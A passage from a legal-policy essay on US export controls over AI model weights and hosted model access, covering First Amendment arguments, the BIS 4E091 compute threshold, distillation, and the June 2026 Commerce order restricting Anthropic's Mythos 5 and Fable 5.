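Kerr's argument is convincing, but unreadability matters less than Rozenshtein suggests. Nobody can read a music file by looking at the numbers in it, yet a law against distributing protest songs as music files would plainly restrict speech. The file is protected because of what people hear when they play it. Protection for weights may therefore depend on whether a model's answers are speech, a question courts have barely begun to consider. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises one of the first judges to face it, who was not persuaded that "words strung together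 by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech.

Rozenshtein accepts part of this. He compares a model to a video game, which the government could not ban even if the game's object code is not itself speech, and he concedes that people may have a right to use AI models. But he argues that most people use models that run on a company's servers, so they do not need the weights. That argument depends on hosted access staying open. The June 2026 order restricted hosted access to two models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing them from everyone. If the government restricted both the weights and the hosted service, users would have a much stronger claim.

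He also makes an exception for someone who posts weights as a protest, for example against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under the *O'Brien* test. More generally, even if a court held that weights are speech, it might follow *Karn* and *Junger* and uphold a control aimed at what a model can do. Thorlin (2026), however, argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government little room to regulate open-weight models.

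As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the June order and argued, among other things, that Anthropic's model is "informational material". As *Harvard Law Review* points out, the ban on restricting such material is in the sanctions statute, not the one behind the EAR, so the argument may not help much against an export control. Techdirt's *Pete Hegseth And His Department Of Unconstitutional Revenge Lose Again In California* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic won a ruling in a California federal court against the Pentagon, which had declared it a national security risk. That case was about the government punishing a company for what it had said, not about weights.

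### Licensing with speech safeguards

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, takes a middle position. He considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. The *Bernstein* opinion, drawing on earlier Supreme Court cases about film censorship and business permits, gives a fairly precise idea of what courts expect from such a system:

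- *Clear criteria.* Officials need specific grounds for refusing a licence. "National security and foreign policy interests" was too vague for the Ninth Circuit panel.
- *A short, fixed deadline.* It has to cover internal appeals and any referral to the President, so that officials cannot block publication by never answering.
- *Prompt review by a court.* An applicant who is refused must be able to get a quick decision from a judge.
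- *The burden on the government.* Officials have to prove that publication would do harm, and may have to start the court case themselves.

Judges disagree about whether the government must start the lawsuit. In a 1990 case about licences for adult businesses, three Supreme Court justices thought it need not do so if applicants were likely to sue anyway. A large AI company with a valuable model probably would sue, but a university group that wants to post a small model might give up.

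American export licensing has few of these safeguards. The law behind the EAR still exempts most licensing decisions from the usual court review of agency action, although people can bring constitutional claims. The 90-day benchmark for licence applications is also much longer than the brief delay that the film cases allowed. The criteria for AI models are even less clear. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, October 2026) described a de facto licensing system for AI models under a framework that the Trump administration had not published. A developer who cannot read a standard can hardly tell whether officials have applied it correctly. Congress may not fix this soon. According to the Cato Institute, the free-expression section of one proposed AI law, GAAIA, only requires the Commerce Secretary to study the subject.

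The practical argument for Vagle's position is that a government that adds safeguards now is less likely to have a court strike down the whole scheme later. But if the deadline passes while officials are still testing a model, the developer can release it, and nobody can recall the copies. A court order that comes a month late is much less useful against released weights than against a film still showing in one cinema. The government could reduce this risk by starting its tests before a developer is ready to publish, or by asking a judge for a short extension when it has evidence of serious danger. It would still have to show a judge that evidence, some of which might be classified.

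## Model weights as a controlled item

In the encryption cases, judges asked whether people can read a file and learn from it. For model weights, export officials must also ask how easily a recipient can copy them, what the recipient can do with them immediately, and whether they help anyone build a better model. Weights resemble an artifact on most of these points, but they can be copied as easily as a document.

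### Machine, program or blueprint

| | Machine tool | Compiled program | Blueprint | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making another copy | Requires a factory | Takes minutes | Takes minutes | Takes minutes or hours |
| What an expert learns by inspecting it | Part of the design | Little, without a lot of work | The design | Very little |
| Use on arrival | Immediate | Immediate, on an ordinary computer | None until somebody builds the item | Immediate, with the architecture and enough chips |
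| Help with a successor | Little | Little | Considerable, for people with the skills | Little about the original training, but a base for further training |

Model weights are most like a compiled program, or object code. Researchers can work out what some parts of a network do, but they can't tell from the weights which data the developer chose or which experiments failed.

Model weights are more useful for building a successor than a compiled program is, because someone who has them can train them further on new data, usually for a small fraction of the cost of the original training. The result may be much better at a particular task. A rival who obtains the weights therefore gets one model and any variants they can make from it, but still has to learn how to train the next generation from scratch.

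Unlike a machine or a blueprint, a model can also answer questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried in its 2025 rule that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts "protocols and troubleshooting information" for making weapons. A user can try the advice, run into problems and ask again, much like a student in the kind of teaching that worried Bucy's task force. But a model probably can't pass on skills that depend on practice with real equipment.

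This suggests that officials should judge weights by what they let the user do, which is how Bucy wanted products to be judged. But unlike with jet engines, officials can't count on the number of copies staying limited.

### Entry 4E091

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export-control entry for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights. The entry required a licence to send them to any country. BIS regarded the weights as the valuable part of a model, and it was also concerned that somebody who holds them can more easily remove the safeguards that make a hosted model refuse to help with weapons.

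BIS made the odd choice of putting the entry in category 4 (computers), group E (technology). Most technology entries depend on another item on the list, but this one listed the information itself and set a numerical threshold for it, as chip entries do. Weights also don't fit the definition of technology very well, since "use" technology has to serve repair and overhaul as well as operation. They fit the definition of software no better, because they are numbers rather than instructions.

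By listing model weights as technology, BIS controlled the trained model but not the methods for training it. If BIS had listed weights as software, a neighbouring entry, 4E001, would apparently have covered the training methods too, because it controls technology required for developing or producing the equipment and software listed in category 4.

Putting weights in group E also made them subject to the deemed export rule, but BIS removed most of the effect by waiving the licence requirement for people working for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 allied countries and territories. A Chinese engineer at an American laboratory could have handled the weights without a licence under this rule.

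### Counting to 10²⁶

The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set the same threshold for requiring developers to report to the government.

The technical notes to the entry explain how to count training operations. In a simple layer with N weights, a computer processing one piece of data multiplies and adds once per weight, which makes 2N operations. It then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. For a layer with a million weights, that is six million operations for each piece of data.

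For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 33 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) operations, or about 10²⁶. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 30,000 chips would take a little over three months.

The resulting weights are a small file by comparison. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second office connection could send them abroad in less than two and a half hours. BIS could expect to notice the 30,000 chips, but not the file transfer.

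Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The formula counts only the operations a computer performs, so for the same count, such a model might have several times as many weights as one that uses them all, and a larger file. Later training, including fine-tuning, also counted towards the total, but collecting and cleaning the data did not.

### Where the weights could go

BIS would normally have refused a licence to export weights outside the 18 allies. Companies based in the allied countries could use an exception if they met certain security requirements. It let them keep the weights almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule did not restrict people abroad from using the models through apps and other online services.

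BIS also claimed authority over some weights that had never been in the United States. Under its *foreign direct product rule* for weights, a model trained abroad fell under the EAR if it passed the threshold and its developer had trained it on certain advanced chips that were subject to the EAR. Suppose a French company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on such chips in Norway. It would have needed an American licence to send the weights to an Indian customer in Mumbai, and BIS would probably have refused. The company couldn't have avoided this requirement by finishing the training on other hardware, because BIS specified that further training did not change the model's status.

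A foreign customer could rent an American cloud company's chips in Texas, train a model there and take the weights home, which would be an export. BIS therefore added a warning sign to its guidance to help cloud companies recognise such customers.

### The threshold that could only rise

Entry 4E091 did not cover weights that anyone could download, because of the general exclusion for published technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also gave other reasons for leaving them out. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Small companies and safety researchers relied on open weights, and BIS judged that "for now" the benefits outweighed the risks.

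It then exempted closed models that were no better than open ones, since nobody would need to steal a closed model if they could download one at least as good. Officials would use common benchmarks to identify the most capable open model, then estimate how many operations it would take to match it using the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations would need no licence under the entry. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, the threshold would in effect triple.

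This does not quite do what BIS intended. A company that used 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train a poor model would have needed a licence even if the open model was better. A company with excellent secret methods could have used 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model far stronger than the open one, and exported it without a licence. The second case is more worrying, and it was foreseeable, because BIS said in the same document that secret algorithmic advances let closed developers get more capability from the same amount of computing.

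To give exporters certainty, BIS also specified that the estimate should not fall when training methods improve. The threshold could therefore rise but not fall, even as the number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling. Anyone could raise it by releasing a sufficiently strong open model, and a Chinese developer that did so would have loosened American controls on American models.

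If a company trained an open model further without publishing the result, the entry did not control the new model unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. For example, if a hospital company added 2 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵, the company would not have needed a licence, even though the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. The entry's figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵ is the one that applies, but BIS's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵, which is probably why summaries by law firms disagree.

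### Rescission

No company ever had to comply with the entry. Compliance was due to start on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the whole rule, and Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

The legal text remained in place for 18 months after the policy ended. GAO reported that the department had only started to rescind the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO also concluded that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. BIS had not submitted the instruction.

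The formal rescission came on November 19, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which deals mainly with foreign data centres. Unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR, but most presumably now fall into the residual class EAR99 and need no licence for most destinations. BIS can still restrict particular models under its other powers, as it did with Mythos and Fable in June 2026.

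Nobody enforced 4E091, so there is no record of refused licences, lost sales or stolen weights to judge it by. But developments in AI since January 2025 are fairly good evidence about its threshold.

### Frontier models below the threshold

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It expected the next generation of models, trained with 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. Models trained with fewer operations were already available from foreign sources, so controlling them seemed pointless.

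Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figures come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). They include the training that follows the initial phase, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. If BIS had enforced 4E091, Anthropic could have sent the weights of most of its new models to almost any country without a licence under that entry.

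An earlier sign came in March 2025, when Willison (2025) passed on a message from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Another came when OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. The research group Epoch AI attributes this mainly to a shift towards *post-training*, the later stage in which developers improve a model's reasoning and behaviour. Most language models had previously used about a hundred times as much computing for *pretraining*, the first stage, as for post-training. OpenAI found that extra post-training brought better returns.

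Kaplan's disclosure covers only most of the year's models, and it is unclear whether Mythos and Fable fall above or below the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that both used more than 10²⁶ operations. If he is right, the threshold would have covered the two models that the Commerce Department later considered dangerous enough to restrict. Nesov also suggests that matching the first version of Fable 5 might still take about 10²⁶ operations with the latest methods. That would make 10²⁶ a better threshold than it seems, although this would be luck and might not last.

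BIS could lower the threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ training operations to identify models whose developers have extra duties, though it does not use that figure to restrict exports. But a lower threshold would do little if BIS kept its exemption for closed models that need fewer operations than the best open one. Once matching the best open model takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations, a threshold of 10²⁵ would leave closed models between the two figures uncontrolled.

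Another possible threshold is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use it to set common limits on development. It would make a poor export threshold because, as Kaplan notes, it does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Companies also measure loss on different datasets, so officials could not compare their figures directly.

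The remaining option is to test what the finished model can do. Testing whether a model can break into computer networks addresses the government's concern much more directly than counting the operations used to train it. But a developer knows the operation count before training starts and learns the test results only afterwards. Results also depend on the tools and instructions testers give the model, so two competent teams could classify the same weights differently. BIS had already accepted some of these problems in 2025, when its allowance for closed models relied on benchmarks.

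### Open release

A control on closed weights can help only until someone publishes comparable weights. In October 2026, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

So even a perfectly effective control on weights might have delayed foreign access to a given level of cyber capability by only about half a year. That estimate has weaknesses. Benchmarks may overstate or understate the abilities of open models, developers could stop publishing them, and the gap may be different in biology. A half-year delay still has some value. Bucy measured success by lead time, and software companies could use those months to find and repair flaws before most attackers had a model that could find them.

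American export law has no good way to extend the delay. Z.ai's published weights are outside the EAR, and were also outside 4E091. BIS could amend the definition of "published", as it did for gun files, but that would mainly bind American developers. Chinese companies would keep publishing, and people who wanted open weights would use theirs.

Publishing an American model's weights would also have exempted them from the controls, as publishing a chip recipe does. A company barred from sending its weights to a customer in Brazil could have posted them online for anyone to download, including that customer.

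After a model's weights are published, officials can still control the chips needed to run it. A terabyte of weights fills the memory of thirteen 80-gigabyte chips, and running the model takes additional memory. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two reduces the thirteen chips to four, but usually makes the model somewhat worse. A company that wants to serve millions of users needs thousands of chips, and export controls may stop it from getting them. A small group that wants to attack a few targets could rent enough chips for a few days. Chip controls are therefore better at limiting a country's total use of AI than at keeping a published model away from criminals.

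### Distillation

*Distillation* copies some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to produce similar answers. The student can have a different architecture, and the developer doesn't need to know how the teacher was trained. This weakens another of Bucy's premises, that having a product reveals little about how to reproduce it.

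The technical notes to 4E091 tried to deal with this. If more than 10 percent of a student model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single teacher model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the student's total. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train the teacher. A tiny student trained entirely on the answers of a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train would have counted as above the threshold.

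Most distillation would probably have stayed well under 10 percent of a model's total training operations. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes about 10²⁵ operations. It then trains the model on a million answers from a closed American model, each 2,000 tokens long. This second step takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly a hundredth of one percent of the total. With a hundred million answers, the share would still be only about 1.2 percent. The company could also have published the answers before training on them, since the notes excluded published data.

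A stricter formula would not have helped much against distillation. A student model trained in Shanghai is already in China, so an American licence requirement for sending it elsewhere comes too late. To stop distillation, a government or company has to detect the queries to the original model as they are made, which means controlling access to the running model.

Distillation is also an imperfect substitute for the weights. The student's developer still needs chips and a reasonably good starting model, and the student may imitate the teacher's answers but be less reliable on unfamiliar problems. Someone with the weights can generate answers without limits or supervision, and can see the probability the teacher assigned to each possible word, which makes better training material. A developer that keeps its weights private can at least block suspicious accounts.

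### Should weights have an entry again?

The best argument for a new entry is that losing a frontier model's weights is permanent, and only a few companies have such weights. BIS noted that American companies may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and each foreign data centre is another place where somebody could steal the weights. A licence requirement lets officials insist on adequate security before a copy leaves the country, although the companies already have their own reasons to protect their weights and a thief won't apply for a licence. The burden could be modest, because companies rarely give their best weights to anyone and BIS can exempt their foreign staff, as it did in the 2025 rule.

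An entry would also be more predictable than an order sent to a single company. Developers would know the test in advance and could dispute its wording during a public comment period.

But the 2025 version would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026 and fallen behind whenever a strong open model appeared. It could not have stopped distillation. A stricter version would have its own drawback, because a foreign bank or ministry that fears losing access to an American model can download a Chinese one that Washington can't take away. Rules on foreign-made weights would also push allied companies towards Chinese models, or at least towards chips that the EAR don't cover.

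On balance, there is a reasonable case for a narrow control-list entry whose main purpose is to secure copies stored abroad. The entry should probably cover models based on tests of specific dangerous abilities, and exempt those below a low compute threshold so that small developers don't have to test. It should stop applying to a model once someone has published weights that do as well on the same tests. The case is much weaker if the aim is to keep China from reaching a given level of capability, because Chinese developers seem to reach it within months by other means.

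BIS would also have to choose again which product group letter to give weights in their export classification number. If it listed them as software, the control would extend to training methods unless BIS wrote an exception.

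## Access to a running model

Most people who use a frontier model never hold its weights, which stay on the company's servers. They send a question, by typing it or through an *API* (an interface that lets other programs use the model), and get an answer back. Export officials had generally not restricted this kind of access. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models. The order lasted 18 days, and it is still unclear whether the department had the power to issue it.

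### The order of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra cybersecurity safeguards. The company had held Mythos back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

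A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get an individual licence for any export, re-export or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and left its other models running.

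*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes to comply. The shutdown took longer. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) describes a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute that evening and stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

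Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. By then more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the order, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

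On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. It also said it had added classifiers (programs that detect and block certain requests) to stop more cybersecurity tasks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that some routine coding requests would go to another model, Opus 4.8, until Anthropic refined the classifiers.

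### Two accounts of the risk

Officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed his researchers' findings to the Treasury Secretary.

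David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side, saying that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. He believed the flaw could make a cyber weapon usable. Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

Anthropic replied that the letter contained no specific details of the threat. It had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass.

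Both accounts could be partly true. A bypass can be dangerous even if the person demonstrating it found only minor flaws, since a more determined attacker might find worse ones. Somebody would have to test how much the bypass let through and compare the results with those from other available models to settle the question. Neither side has published such a test.

The government's treatment of other companies makes its case look weaker. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. He also reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. But according to Mayer Brown, another developer said on June 26 that it was limiting a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

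### What an is-informed letter can do

An *is-informed letter* is a notice in which BIS tells one company that specified exports now need a licence. It takes effect immediately and can be confidential. BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments. The government had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

A letter of this kind changes which exports need a licence. It presumably cannot change what counts as an export, because that depends on the statute and the regulations. Even if Lutnick was right about the danger, he needed a legal basis for treating access to the models as an export.

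He cited two provisions. One of them, section 744.22 of the EAR (15 CFR 744.22), covers military intelligence and lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even one that is not on a control list, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military intelligence user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about this risk. But they know of no earlier case in which the government used the provision to require licences for every foreign person in the world.

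The government could answer that a Russian intelligence officer is unlikely to register an account under his own name and country. That is reasonable, but he could also steal or borrow an American's account. A ban on all foreigners is therefore too broad for its stated purpose, and it would still miss spies who use American accounts.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It fits a worldwide control better because it is not limited to a list of countries. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), written by a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, also treats the controls as unprecedented.

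However, the department may have to identify an emerging technology through a formal process before controlling it. On June 18 a group of lawmakers asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they believed the statute required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A month later BIS's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. He may be right about is-informed letters in general, but the statute may still require a review for emerging technologies.

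### The weights, the answers or any use at all

Lutnick's order named the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" and the "Claude Fable 5 Model". Those names could refer to the weights, particular answers, or any use of the models, and the legal case for the order depends on which he meant.

| What the order might control | What the user receives | Fit with the export rules |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing, unless the user gets a copy | Good |
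| Particular answers | The answer itself | Good, if it contains controlled technology or source code |
| Any use of the model | Whatever answers the user asks for | Poor |

The weights are the easiest case. Sending them to a data centre in Ireland would be an export, and giving a copy to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would probably be a release. But a control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers, so Anthropic could have kept the service running. It would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein points out that this might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

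Anthropic understood the order to cover all access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes it as a control on "the mere usage" of AI models. A company facing criminal charges if it didn't comply within roughly 90 minutes would be very unlikely to risk a narrower reading.

Using a model does not seem to be an export in itself. Under the deemed export rule, a release has to reveal technology or source code to a foreign person. Somebody who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract sees a summary and learns nothing about the model's weights, architecture or training. They might be able to extract something controlled by asking other questions, but BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

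BIS has also addressed cloud services in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, it has consistently held that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied for years on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026. Advisory opinions are not regulations, and BIS could change its position. But a company that followed published advice for over a decade could fairly expect BIS to announce a change before enforcing it.

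The rule for object code supports the same conclusion. A foreign engineer in Ohio may receive a complete controlled program in object code and run it as often as she likes, and this is not a deemed export. A user of Fable 5 receives less, because the model stays on Anthropic's servers. It would be odd for the law to let the engineer have a whole program but require a licence for the output of one she never receives.

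This comparison only works inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. When a user in Paris queries a model hosted in the United States, the weights stay in the country, so only the answer could be an export.

Harvard Law Review suggests another defence, that the models might count as published because so many people could use them. The argument seems weak. Published software is free of controls because anyone can get it and pass it on, but customers could not pass on Fable 5.

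The House also seems to have doubted that the existing rules cover remote access. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending when Lutnick withdrew his order. The vote is only moderate evidence of doubt, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency may already have.

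### The government's best reply

The government could argue that the distinction between using a program and learning from it does not hold for AI models. An accounting program only does accounts, but a frontier model can explain how a weapon works or write an attack program. A rival can also train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this.

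*Harvard Law Review* replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code too, yet BIS does not treat object code as a release. The cases differ somewhat because a company can automate distillation on a large scale, but distilling a model does not teach the company how its developer trained it. The distillation argument would also apply to any strong hosted model, and the order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

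The government has a better argument if it relies on the model's answers. If Fable 5 would give foreign users controlled technology once its safeguards failed, each answer containing that technology might be an unlicensed export, and Anthropic could not reliably tell which answers these were. On this view, officials could stop all foreign use until the company had repaired the safeguards. This would also explain why Lutnick withdrew the controls around the time that Anthropic added new classifiers.

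Rozenshtein accepts that such a ban could be justified, depending on how well the safeguards worked. But Lutnick did not identify particular answers or say which controlled items they might help somebody build. The ban would also have restricted answers that did not exist yet, which looks like the potential access that BIS excluded. And the argument supports a control only for countries where the technology would need a licence, so it is much harder to justify stopping a Canadian from using the model for a task such as editing a letter.

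### When an answer is controlled technology

The EAR defines technology, and the ITAR defines technical data, by what the information is for, not by who produced it. If a description of a missile guidance system is controlled when an engineer writes it, it is also controlled when a model generates it. Just Security points out that neither BIS nor the State Department has issued authoritative guidance on how to apply these definitions to AI.

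Suppose a user in Shanghai asks a model how to make an advanced chip. An explanation of how transistors work needs no licence, because it is in any textbook. If the model gives a production recipe with an unpublished step that brings the chip over the controlled threshold, the answer is probably controlled technology. An American citizen in Ohio could receive the same answer without a licence, but would need one to email it to Shanghai. If a Chinese colleague in Ohio on a work visa asked the model for it, the answer could be a deemed export.

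The added step might also be wrong. An incorrect recipe is probably not "necessary" for producing anything, so the legal status of an answer may depend on whether it works. The company cannot easily check this, and certainly not in the seconds before the user sees the answer.

Just Security argues that an answer written for one user does not automatically count as published. But if thousands of users got nearly the same recipe, it would start to look like an article in an online database.

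If a model writes a controlled attack program for a foreign national in California, giving that person the source code is a deemed export, but giving them only the compiled program (object code) is not, although the compiled program is easier to use. The exclusion for object code makes little sense unless the worry is that someone will learn how to write such programs, rather than that someone will run one.

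The Law Reform Institute, a research group, tested whether public models produce controlled information. Working with an expert who had classified items for the State Department, it asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of weapons and military equipment. The testers did not try to get around any safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

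This is good evidence that the problem exists, but not of how large it is. The institute did not measure how often the models gave such answers, and the test items were not designed to check whether the information was correct. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the test. The test concerned ITAR data, so it does not show how often models reveal technology controlled under the EAR.

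### Who exports the answer

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". A user in Shanghai cannot be the exporter, because they receive the item abroad. Just Security concludes that the exporter is most likely the company that runs the model, at least if that company also developed the model. The company decides who gets an account, which questions the model refuses and whether a filter checks the answers.

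That conclusion is reasonable but uncomfortable, because civil liability does not depend on intent and a company could owe a penalty after a stranger tricked its model. Unlike a company that can check a drawing before emailing it abroad, an AI company sends out answers that nobody has read.

The exporter is harder to identify when another business stands between the AI company and the user. Suppose an American law firm builds a tool on Anthropic's API and lets a developer in Toronto use it. Anthropic sends the model's answers to an American customer, which decides to show them to someone in Canada. The law firm may be the exporter, even though it doesn't control how the model behaves. The user can also supply the controlled information. If an engineer pastes in her employer's secret drawing and a colleague abroad reads the model's summary, her employer seems more responsible than the AI company.

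To comply fully, an AI company would have to classify each answer and know each user's nationality and location. Users can lie about both, and an expert may need hours to classify one technical document. The company could refuse every question near a controlled subject, but the control lists cover so much of aerospace, electronics and manufacturing that the model would be much less useful to engineers and students.

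*Just Security* therefore proposes that the government concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, accept that filters sometimes fail, and consider whether foreign models give the same answers. This seems sensible. If a Chinese open-weight model answers a question equally well, requiring American companies to get a licence mostly sends users elsewhere. But the government would have to tell companies which subjects it cares about most, and that list would interest foreign intelligence services.

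### After the withdrawal

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*).

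Legion argued that no statute authorised the order. It also relied on the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. According to Rasser, the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against the administration's emergency tariffs. The argument looks fairly strong against a power to switch off AI services worldwide. The government could reply that Congress deliberately gave it broad authority over exports because security threats are hard to predict.

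No ruling in the case appears to have been reported as of early December 2026. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so a court may decide that there is nothing left to rule on, as the Dutch appeal court did in Fouchier's case. Legion could argue that the government might issue such an order again, since Lutnick expressly kept that option open on June 26.

Kessler defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July (S&P Global, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about the report that Jassy had raised concerns. Kessler neither confirmed nor denied it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, and that the office responsible was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. He did not explain what the centre had found, or how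 its findings fit with the reported approval of Fable 5 a few days earlier.

He also pointed to President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, as the current framework for new models. It lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners who get it early. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. But Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow this route, and after the events of June 2026 they may not feel free to refuse.

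Agencies were due to complete the framework by August 1 but had not published it by October 13. Conner lists questions this left open, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether participating companies can still share models with foreign governments.

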